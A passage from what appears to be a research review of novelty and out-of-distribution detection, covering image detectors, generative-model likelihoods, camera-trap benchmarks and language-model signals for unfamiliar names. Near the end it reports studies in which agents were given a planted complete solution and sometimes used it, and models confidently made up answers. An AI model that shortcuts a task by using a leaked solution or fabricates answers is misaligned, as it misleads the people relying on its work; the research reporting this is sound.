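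This still helps a developer who wants to know whether an object belongs to a fixed list of classes. The encoder may have features for hoverboards even if the list contains only cars, bicycles and pedestrians. But good results on such a test don't show that the encoder would have useful features for a vehicle invented after its training data were collected.

The detector also needs reference data that exclude the novel class. Balachandran learned this from a benchmark that mistakenly counted memos, a type of office document, as novel although the network and the detector had both trained on them. Memos had distinct features, and an oracle could identify them perfectly, but the detector had an AUROC of 0.326 because it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. For a web-scale model, the developer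 has to define what counts as known separately from what the encoder has seen.

### How extra features can hide an anomaly

Adding features can even make detection worse. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, show this with a simple model in which normal data have *d* independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An anomaly differs only in one feature, whose mean is Δ instead of 0. The detector doesn't know which feature matters, so it measures the squared distance from the centre:

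A(x) = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

For normal data, this score has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √(2*d*). The anomaly raises the mean by Δ². The size of the signal relative to the normal variation is therefore

Δ² / √(2d)

With Δ = 3, this ratio is about 2 for 10 features and 0.2 for 1,000. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the AUROC falls from about 0.85 to 0.56. The anomaly deviates by the same amount in both cases, but with 1,000 features, random variation in the other 999 hides it.

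Reiss and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. They chose one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, treated one of its values as normal and tried to detect the others. The next table compares the AUROCs of a nearest-neighbour detector and a linear oracle, both using the features of a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

| What was unusual | Nearest neighbour | Oracle |
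|---|---|---|
| Model of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Identity of a face | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The detector was almost perfect when the object or person was new, but it did poorly on expressions, hair and beards. On the celebrity photographs, which supplied the hair and beard tests, the detector averaged 0.581 and the oracle 0.887. The features contained much of the information needed for these tests, but distance gave more weight to other differences between the faces.

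Labels can train a network to represent the right attribute, if the developer knows what it is. When Reiss and colleagues trained a network with labels for car model, nearest-neighbour detection of new car models had an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.671 when the labels were for viewing angle. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that even a perfect foundation model would not provide one set of features that suits every anomaly detection task.

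This may explain why auxiliary training helped the max logit much more than the Mahalanobis score, since the features that separate the 80 auxiliary classes are often irrelevant to the 10 known ones. A detector that has no novel examples to learn from can count every feature, which dilutes the evidence, or focus on the ones that identify the known classes, in which case it is again measuring familiarity.

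### How far is the limitation inherent?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter. Whichever images a detector accepts, a novel source could produce only images of that kind. This also applies to a detector that responds to novelty itself, so the proof does not specifically support the familiarity hypothesis.

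Dietterich and Guyer's stronger conclusion holds well for a small classifier scored by its max logit. The classifier's weights come from the known classes, and adding 80 more classes didn't change the basic pattern. The conclusion holds less well for the encoder. Garrepalli's networks kept much of the information about classes absent from training, and kept more when they were also trained to reconstruct their images. The limitation therefore comes from training the encoder only to classify and then scoring images with the class weights. Learning from known classes doesn't by itself rule out features that could reveal novel ones.

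A lack of features is no longer the main obstacle for a model pretrained on web-scale data, at least for the everyday objects in these tests. The detector still needs a rule for which features count as evidence of novelty, and neither pretraining nor the known classes fully determine that rule. Familiarity detection is a sensible default here, but not the only option, because a developer can add assumptions about what kinds of novelty to look for.

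## Can a detector respond to novelty itself?

So far, detectors can respond to novelty itself only partly. Researchers have built scores that rise when an image contains something a network's class features leave out, and some of these scores catch novel objects that a familiarity score misses. But most still rely on features learned from familiar data or on assumptions about what kind of novelty will appear.

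A detector that responds to novelty itself has to react to content that its class features don't account for. In the invented network, the cactus's spines should raise the novelty score even though no feature responds to spines. The half-hidden dog should not raise it, because everything visible is familiar. The class weights can't supply this signal, so it has to come from the image itself, from a system that finds objects without naming them, or from a model of how probable the image is.

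### Content the network cannot explain

*Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019) describes a system that splits an image's content into a part that a model of the known data can reconstruct and a residual that it can't. For a photograph of a yellow daisy, the best reconstruction was a pile of yellow lemons. The residual showed the flower's dark centre and the fine texture of its petals, but hardly any yellow, because the reconstruction already included that colour.

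Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add a residual of this kind to a familiarity score:

A(x) = F(x) + w G(x)

Here *F* is the summed distance from the image's features to the two nearest feature vectors from normal training images, so it rises when familiar features are missing. *G* measures how much of the image the network leaves unexplained, and *w* balances the two.

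To compute *G*, they use a B-cos network, which replaces the usual weighted sum of inputs *x* and weights *w* with

‖x‖ ‖w‖ |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign(cos(x, w))

With *B* = 1.5, the value they use, a cosine of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.85, but a cosine of 0.5 shrinks to 0.35. A unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights. For any given image, the whole network also reduces to a single linear map, whose weights θ(x) show what in the image produced the output. The novelty score compares this explanation with the image:

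G(x) = 1 − cos(θ(x), x)

Suppose five numbers describe the earlier cat picture: 3 for fur, 2 for the snout, 0 for wheels, 0 for windows and 6 for a pattern the network has never learned. If the explanation covers only the fur and the snout, its cosine with the picture is 0.52 and *G* is 0.48. The half-hidden dog has less fur and snout than a whole dog but no other features, so its *G* is 0. Unlike the max logit, *G* therefore responds to the unlearned pattern but not to the loss of familiar features.

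In practice, a classifier also ignores much of what is in a familiar photograph, such as the grass behind a dog, and this raises *G* too. The score works only if novel images leave more unexplained than familiar ones do.

Sivaprasad and Fritz tested the combined score on eight datasets, treating one class at a time as normal. They trained a B-cos vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, to separate the normal class from artificial outliers. The table compares the combined score's AUROC with those of FITYMI, a leading familiarity-based method, and PatchCore, which specialises in industrial defects. The close pairs match each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class hardest to tell from it, such as dogs with wolves.

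| Test | FITYMI | PatchCore | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.672 | 0.993 |
| Car models | 0.908 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
| Close pairs | 0.894 | 0.672 | 0.911 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec) | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| Printed average, eight datasets | 0.938 | 0.721 | 0.953 |

The printed averages overstate the combined score's lead over FITYMI. The combined score's eight results average 0.946, not the printed 0.953, and FITYMI's results average 0.939, so the lead is 0.007. The printed 0.953 matches the combined score's average when the industrial data are excluded, but FITYMI then averages 0.949.

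FITYMI also uses a different network, so comparing the combined score with and without *G* is a better test of *G*. Adding *G* raised the average accuracy on the close pairs from 0.886 to 0.918. Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves but stayed at 0.83 for trucks against pickup trucks.

Sivaprasad and Fritz also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on the car, close-pair and industrial tests. They used oracle thresholds, set for each class using knowledge of which test images were anomalies, which a deployed detector would not have. The reduction therefore shows that *G* carries extra information, but not how many more anomalies a deployed detector would catch.

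They also had to choose where in the network to compute *G*, and they compared the explanation with the pixels for industrial defects, with sixth-layer features for distant classes, and with features near the output for close relatives. A developer therefore has to know roughly what kind of novelty to expect. Near the output, the "unexplained" content consists of features that the pretrained layers already supply. ImageNet includes wolves and pickup trucks, so the close pairs test whether a detector can use neglected features, as COSTARR does, more than whether it can detect something entirely new.

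The industrial result is the most awkward for this approach, because a scratch on a metal part seems like a good example of content that a network can't explain. PatchCore has no measure of novelty and only compares small patches with patches from normal images. But a scratch within a small patch must replace some of the normal surface, which makes the patch less familiar. Looking at small regions therefore lets a familiarity score detect additions to an image.

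### Finding objects without naming them

Dietterich and Guyer suggest a similar way around the limitation for whole objects, which is to train a detector of generic "interesting image content" and check whether each region it finds activates as many learned features as expected. A region that clearly contains something but activates few features may hold a novel object. In the earlier picture of a dog beside a cactus, the whole image had a dog logit of 6.25, but the cactus region alone would score 0.5, well below the threshold.

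An ordinary object detector is poorly suited to this because it learns to draw boxes around labelled classes and treat everything else as background. A class-agnostic detector learns what makes a good box around any object. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) uses one that predicts how well each box is centred on an object, *c*, and how closely it overlaps the object's true bounding box, *b*. The confidence is √(*cb*), so a box with *c* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.63, whatever the object is.

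Their system then scores each box for novelty. It sorts the features of training objects into clusters that stand in for classes and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster. It draws unlikely points from these distributions to use as artificial outliers, and learns to separate them from the real objects.

The table shows average recall, a measure of how many novel objects the system both boxed accurately and flagged when allowed up to 100 boxes per image. Each column gives the best result among the versions or methods tested.

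| Training images | Novel objects | Class-based detectors | Class-agnostic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VOC) | Objects from COCO | 20.6% | 17.8% |
| Road scenes | Objects from COCO | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Baggage X-rays (DBF6) | Firearms and their parts | 35.4% | 58.9% |
| Baggage X-rays (SIXray10) | Firearms | 0.8% | 35.6% |
| Thermal surveillance | Vehicles | 0.0% | 18.2% |

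The last two rows show that a system can miss a novel object before computing any novelty score, because it never locates the object. The thermal images used for training had labels only for people, bicycles and motorcycles, and the class-based detectors never found the vehicles. On the everyday photographs, whose 20 labelled classes include several animals and vehicles, the class-based detectors did slightly better.

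Finding more novel objects reduced the average recall of known objects from 52.5% to less than 20% on the thermal images, and from 65.4% to about 55% on SIXray10.

This system still does not respond to novelty alone. The first stage detects objects, but it was trained on known ones, so it may miss a patch of fog or a spill. The second stage measures how far the object is from familiar clusters. A half-hidden dog would show too few familiar features, so the system could still raise a false alarm.

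Segmentation avoids boxes by scoring every pixel, which suits small debris on a road. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into street scenes and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart using DINOv2 features. If known and unknown pixels are equally common in training, the classifier's probabilities give the ratio

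p(z | unknown) / p(z | known) = P(unknown | z) / P(known | z)

where *z* is the feature vector at one position. A high ratio means that the features are more typical of the pasted objects than of the street.

An ordinary classifier can give extreme ratios for features unlike any in its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore train their classifier to output separate amounts of evidence for "unknown" and "known", and use the ratio (*e*_unknown + 1) / (*e*_known + 1) as the score. Evidence of 9 for "unknown" and 0 for "known" gives a score of 10. With no evidence for either, the score is 1, which favours neither.

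They tested the detector on five road benchmarks with animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of known pixels on average, and its average precision was 90.9%. The evidence-based training helped most on a benchmark of lost cargo, where it cut the false-alarm rate from 6.6% to 1.2%. UNO, a competing detector that outlines whole objects before classifying them, has results on four of the benchmarks. Its average precision there was almost the same (93.3% against 93.4%) and its false-alarm rate was slightly lower (2.4% against 2.8%), but it was trained on more data.

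This detector does respond to something present in the image. The lost cargo differs from the COCO objects used in training, so the response extends beyond copies of those objects. But the detector failed to flag the tyres of unknown vehicles and parts of trailers. Hölle and colleagues attribute this to the street scenes used for training, which contain ordinary vehicles with the same parts. Features shared with familiar objects therefore still cause misses, though only over part of an object.

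### Modelling the probability of an image

A generative model seems to need neither class features nor object boxes. It learns a probability density *p*(x) that is high for images like its training data, and a detector can flag any image with a low density. An elephant's trunk should lower the density even if no classifier needed a trunk feature.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a model that can compute its density exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p*(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about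 3,300 bits, which means the model assigned a typical house number a density some 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

The same happened with handwritten digits in a model trained on clothing, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five Glow models did not help. Plain images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect works in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

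Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. A bell curve shows the effect. If a model with mean 0 and variance σ² receives data with mean 0 and variance *v*, the average log density is

−½ log(2πσ²) − v / (2σ²)

With σ² = 4, the last term is −0.5 for data like the training data (*v* = 4) and −0.125 for foreign data with *v* = 1. The foreign data therefore get the higher density, even though the model fits its training data perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their density. Their derivation is an approximation for a restricted version of Glow, but it predicts the observed order of densities for any parameters that version could learn.

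This is puzzling because models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, resolve this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very dense region can have almost no probability if it is thin enough.

In their three-dimensional example, known data are spread over a flat disc and foreign data lie along a needle. If both have a spread of 1 and a thickness of 0.0001, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, even if only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Simple images resemble the needle because they can vary in fewer independent ways.

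Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate an image's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary without leaving the dense region. Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and its dimension are high. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, density alone had an AUROC of 0.063 on a flow model (the family Glow belongs to) and 0.064 on a diffusion model. Adding dimension raised these to 0.936 and 0.944. But on celebrity faces, the combined detector reached only 0.655 and 0.648. These figures are also optimistic because they were calculated with the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and a developer could find those thresholds only with the novel images.

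The bias toward simple images doesn't seem limited to one model or dataset. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports the same ranking for several generative models and DINOv2. Even networks trained only on the most complex images, or on just one of them, gave simpler images a higher density. Density therefore measures simplicity as well as familiarity, and a complicated photograph of a known object can look more novel than a plain one of something new. But *Resultant* (2024) notes that complexity doesn't explain failures where the known and novel images are similarly complex.

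Another repair is the typicality test, which *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies to single images:

A(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

Here *H* is the model's entropy, the average of −log *p* over its own samples. The test flags both unusually high and unusually low densities, so it can detect the house-number images. It misses a novel image whose density is typical.

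Other repairs divide the model's density by a second model's density. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) treats these methods as different guesses about the distribution of unknown data, such as background statistics or images in general. Using the density alone amounts to guessing that unknown data are uniformly distributed, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the optimal score if that guess is right. But images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values would look like static, while the novel images that matter usually show real scenes.

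A wrong guess can make detection worse. When Kamkari and colleagues used house numbers as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, density alone had an AUROC of 0.987. A correction for image complexity lowered it to 0.771, and a ratio of two densities lowered it to 0.302. Both methods had improved detection when CIFAR-10 was the known data and house numbers were the novel data.

Density works better on features than on pixels, but its performance again depends on the encoder. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on the features of ImageNet photographs and tested it on four collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.932 with features from DINOv2 but 0.638 with features from MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. A simple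 nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.931 and 0.666 on the same features. The encoder therefore mattered far more than the density model, which had almost no advantage over an ordinary measure of familiarity.

The method in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) disturbs an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of known images, which corrects the order of the densities the flow model assigns. The correction persisted even when the flow model received meaningless noise instead of the image. The model couldn't have detected anything new in an image it never received, so the useful information must have come from the comparison with known images.

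### Does the detector recognise novelty or a dataset?

A detector can appear to detect novelty because it has learned to recognise the dataset that supplies the novel images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this inflates results. They fitted one detector in the usual way, to known images and half of a novel dataset, and kept the other half for testing. They fitted a control detector to known images and other novel datasets only, then tested both detectors on the same images. The difference between the two AUROCs is the inflation.

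They ran this comparison on 11 ImageNet networks with five novel datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 networks with six novel datasets. The table shows the average AUROC for scores with increasing freedom to fit the novel data. The 13 measures, such as distance from the nearest class average, summarize an image's features. Both columns in the second row use one constant, chosen either on a designated validation dataset or on the other novel datasets.

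| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, control | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Weights for 13 measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, fitting weights to all the features appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.098, but the gain on unseen datasets was only 0.025. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain was 0.137, but the AUROC fell by 0.061 on unseen datasets. The usual procedure of fitting on half of a dataset and testing on the other half doesn't reveal the problem, because a detector that has learned to recognise the textures in one half will also recognise them in the other. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

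Lee and Kang traced the inflation to information about individual classes. They gave a detector an image's distance to every class average, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.168 and 0.068. With the fixed order, the detector can learn that one novel dataset tends to fall near certain classes, but this doesn't help it detect a novel dataset that falls near different classes.

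For a linear score, they derive the size of the loss:

d′(usual) − d′(control) = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here *d*′ is the gap between the average scores of known and novel images, in standard deviations. Δ is the shift from the known images to the target dataset in feature space, and θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other datasets. For a shift of length 2, *d*′ falls by 0.2 standard deviations when cos θ is 0.9 and by 1.2 when it is 0.4. On the ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

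For such detectors, the formula defines "novelty itself" as whatever direction different kinds of novel data share. That direction was fairly consistent when the detector could not distinguish the classes (average cosine 0.91), but much less so when it could (0.42).

Lee and Kang did not test explanation-based scores, object finders or density models, so their figures don't show how much of those gains would survive. The road detector already meets part of the standard, because its training objects come from COCO and most of its test objects don't. The explanation-based score was trained on artificial outliers, so it could not have memorised a novel dataset. However, its reported reduction in missed anomalies was measured with thresholds fitted to the test anomalies. A stricter test would choose the layer, the weight *w* and the threshold using some kinds of anomaly, then count the misses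 and false alarms on a kind not used to choose them.

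## What does this imply for noticing new situations in language models and deployed systems?

If a familiarity-based detector raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that a situation is known, because a new situation can contain many familiar features. An alarm is more informative, but it doesn't identify what has changed. Wildlife cameras have both problems, and language models have similar ones when their input contains unfamiliar names or settings.

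### Several kinds of novelty in one camera network

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) presents Novel Snapshot Serengeti, a benchmark of 163,560 images from 225 motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania. Each training image shows one of ten known species, standing or moving, in daylight. The test images add five kinds of novelty: new species, new activities (eating or resting), several known species together, both known activities together, and new conditions such as night or fog.

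Different kinds of novelty call for different responses. A new species requires a new class. Two known species in one picture don't, but the system can no longer treat all the animals in a picture as the same species. For night images, the system needs training on dark pictures of known animals. A new species and a zebra in the dark can both produce a low max logit, so the logit alone can't determine which response is needed.

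Tematelewo's baseline system, DCA-SS (detect, characterise and accommodate), therefore combines several signals. An existing animal detector draws a box around each animal, and a transformer computes species and activity logits for each box. DCA-SS then averages the logits in two different orders:

- Mean of max logits: take the largest logit in each box, then average over the boxes.
- Max of mean logits: average each class's logit over the boxes, then take the largest average.

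The invented dog-and-train network shows why the order matters.

| Two boxes | Dog and train logits | Mean of max | Max of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 6, −3 and 6, −3 | 6 | 6 |
| A dog and a train | 6, −3 and −3, 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two cactuses | 0.25, 0.25 twice | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two low values suggest a new class, while a high first value and a low second one suggest a mixture of known classes. But two half-hidden dogs would score 1.5 on both, much like a new class. DCA-SS adds a density estimate based on an early layer of the network to detect changes in lighting and weather. A small classifier turns all the signals into a probability for each kind of novelty. It learns from examples of novelty, so the system can identify a kind of change only if its developers anticipated it.

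DCA-SS raises an alarm when the novelty probabilities of the latest 40 images differ enough from those of the first 300. It then requests labels for up to half of the following images and retrains on the labeled images. The table shows results from separate trials. F1 measures how well a system identifies the species present in novel images, or the activities in the two activity trials.

| What changed | AUROC | Labels requested (limit 750) | F1 without novelty handling | F1 with DCA-SS |
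|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species | 0.83 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| New activities | 0.71 | 735 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Known species together | 0.96 | 735 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Known activities together | 0.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 | 735 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Night | 1.00 | 740 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Snow | 0.74 | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 745 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The system raised no alarm when known activities appeared together, so it never requested the labels it needed to discover its mistake. Taken literally, an AUROC of 0.00 means that the system scored every novel image as more familiar than every known one. A reversal this complete should have shifted the scores enough to raise the alarm unless few of the images were novel, so the figure may be an artefact.

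In a further trial without any novelty, DCA-SS raised a false alarm and requested 570 labels. Retraining on them lowered its F1 for activities on ordinary images from 0.95 to 0.88.

Detecting a change often helped very little. DCA-SS detected the new species and obtained 720 labels, but F1 rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. Tematelewo blames the retraining step, which failed completely on rare new species and activities.

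Of the four changes in conditions, detection was best at night, when the original classifier performed worst, and worst in fog, when the classifier performed best. Fog may have left enough familiar features for the classifier to keep working and for the detector to detect little difference. The comparison is rough because each trial used different test images.

Each trial also contained only one kind of novelty, whereas real sites can vary in several ways at once. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* that even at a fixed site, images change with the season, the weather and the mix of animals. Familiarity scores are still a sensible starting point for field systems. When Chen and colleagues compared 38 open-set methods on unknown insects, simple scores computed from an already trained classifier remained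 a strong baseline.

### Known and unknown names in language models

A language model faces a similar problem when a user asks about someone it has learned nothing about. It can decline to answer or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals that might influence this choice in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active components, called latents, from a large learned set. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent, they calculated

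s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and selected the latent whose lowest *s* over the four categories was highest. They found a "known" latent by reversing the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

These latents also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known latent slightly reduced refusals in Gemma but not in Llama.

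Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer questions by default. The chat format activates features that push it towards saying it can't answer, and any name activates, by default, a second group of features for unfamiliar names. If the model recognises the name, known-entity features suppress both groups. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines because it doesn't recognise the name. Artificially activating the known-answer features makes it name a seemingly random sport.

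This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

### Is an "unknown name" signal a response to novelty?

The evidence from Claude suggests that the signal mainly reflects a lack of recognition. Claude's unfamiliar-name features are active unless something suppresses them, much like the absence features in image networks. When the model processes a name it recognises, suppressing its known-answer features makes the unfamiliar-name features more active, even though the text contains nothing new.

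It is less clear how Gemma and Llama compute their unknown latents. Ferrando and colleagues selected these latents for their link to failed recall, so an obscure footballer from the 1950s would count as unknown, as would an invented one. They also tested whether the latents respond to improbable words, which would be closer to detecting novelty directly. The correlation between the unknown latent and the probability of the current word was at most 0.047 in all three models.

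The resemblance to the familiarity hypothesis has limits. Neither line of work was designed to test the hypothesis, and neither separated the effects of missing and new features on a novelty score, as Dietterich and Guyer did. Chat models also learn during training to decline questions, whereas an image classifier needs an added threshold to turn a low logit into a rejection.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The last column follows from the other two because the share of titles that activate at least one latent can't exceed the sum of those two columns.

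| Model | Known latent active | Unknown latent active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | At least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | At least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | At least 10.6% |

With Gemma 2 2B, a system that treated every title as known unless the unknown latent was active would accept 47% of the new songs. Requiring the known latent to be active would reduce this to 6%, but would also reject any known song that fails to activate it. Some of the new titles may repeat phrases or older titles from the training data, so these figures probably overstate the errors somewhat.

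### Familiar names with unfamiliar facts

A language model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model names a famous paper that he didn't write. His name weakly activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. For a less famous researcher, the model replies that it can't confidently name a paper. The Karpathy error resembles a missed novelty, because the familiar name stops the model from declining when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

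Fame doesn't explain invented answers in general. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examines questions in which a model chooses between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of those where the models chose the wrong scientist. Choosing between two names is a different task from deciding whether to answer, but the result is evidence against attributing every such error to misplaced familiarity.

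Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured familiarity with names in twelve models before they began to answer. The names included 1,200 real Polish people and places, grouped by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. In all four model families, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using the models' internal activations.

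Its score also rose with popularity in Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, with a correlation of 0.57. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11, so obscure real names scored almost as high as famous ones. In another model, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28, which suggests that the score depends on the model's training data.

Familiarity information did not always affect what the models did. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although even for the most popular tenth of names only 16% of its answers were correct. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that declined questions on its own. Brzezinka could raise its refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower those for unknown names from 73% to 0%, by shifting its activations along a single familiarity direction. A developer therefore has to check separately whether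 a model internally represents unfamiliarity and whether that information affects its answers.

The same signal is also a poor substitute for checking answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) used it to separate well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, but Brzezinka notes that it was much less useful for predicting whether an answer would be correct. In the newer experiments, methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average than methods applied beforehand.

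### Agents in changed environments

Noticing a changed setting is a broader task than recognising a name. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents that complete tasks by typing commands. The researchers made one unannounced change to each task's environment, chosen to break something a successful solution relied on. For example, they might make the folder where the agent would normally save its work read-only. The goal stayed the same, and the task could still be solved.

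Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. On the first set, telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the loss on average.

Singh and colleagues then used a judge based on GPT-5.5, one of the seven models they tested, to assess how far the agents got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both detected the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Much of Grok-4.20's failure therefore came after detection, as it did with the Serengeti cameras.

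A broken assumption is often obvious because it causes an error, as when an agent tries to write to a read-only folder. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested an unexpected addition that still let the agent do the task the usual way. They placed a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent came across it and whether it then opened or used it.

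On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, which involves everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in 0.5%.

Agents may therefore respond more readily when something they expect is missing than when something new appears, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts for image classifiers. But the two experiments used different measures and mostly different models, and neither examined internal features. An agent might also notice the solution but not use it because doing so looks like cheating. A fairer test would add and remove equally useful things in the same tasks.

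Training can improve how agents handle change. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks, its success rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the same tasks raised success on changed tasks to 27.6% and left success on unchanged tasks almost the same. The same automated process created the training and test changes, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of change. On a harder set of tasks, success on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

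### How much does silence tell us?

The value of silence depends on how often the detector misses novel inputs. If a share π of inputs is novel, the detector misses a share *m* of those, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of known inputs, then

P(novel | no alarm) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

In the ImageNet-OOD tests described earlier, the max logit on a ResNet-50 missed 80.4% of novel images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of inputs are novel, an image that raises no alarm still has an 8.6% chance of being novel. An alarm raises the chance to about 30%. With the largest DINOv2 model, which missed 44.8%, the chance is 5.0% without an alarm and 55% with one.

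A low false-alarm rate is therefore no reason to trust a detector when it raises no alarm. *m* may be even higher for near-novel classes, and it is unknown for kinds of novelty that nobody has tested. The same reasoning applies when a language model answers instead of declining, since it may have recognised only the name.

Developers can rely less on the absence of a novelty alarm by requiring positive evidence that a system has recognized a situation before it takes a high-stakes or irreversible action. They should also measure how often the detector misses each kind of novelty they expect, including familiar things in new combinations.

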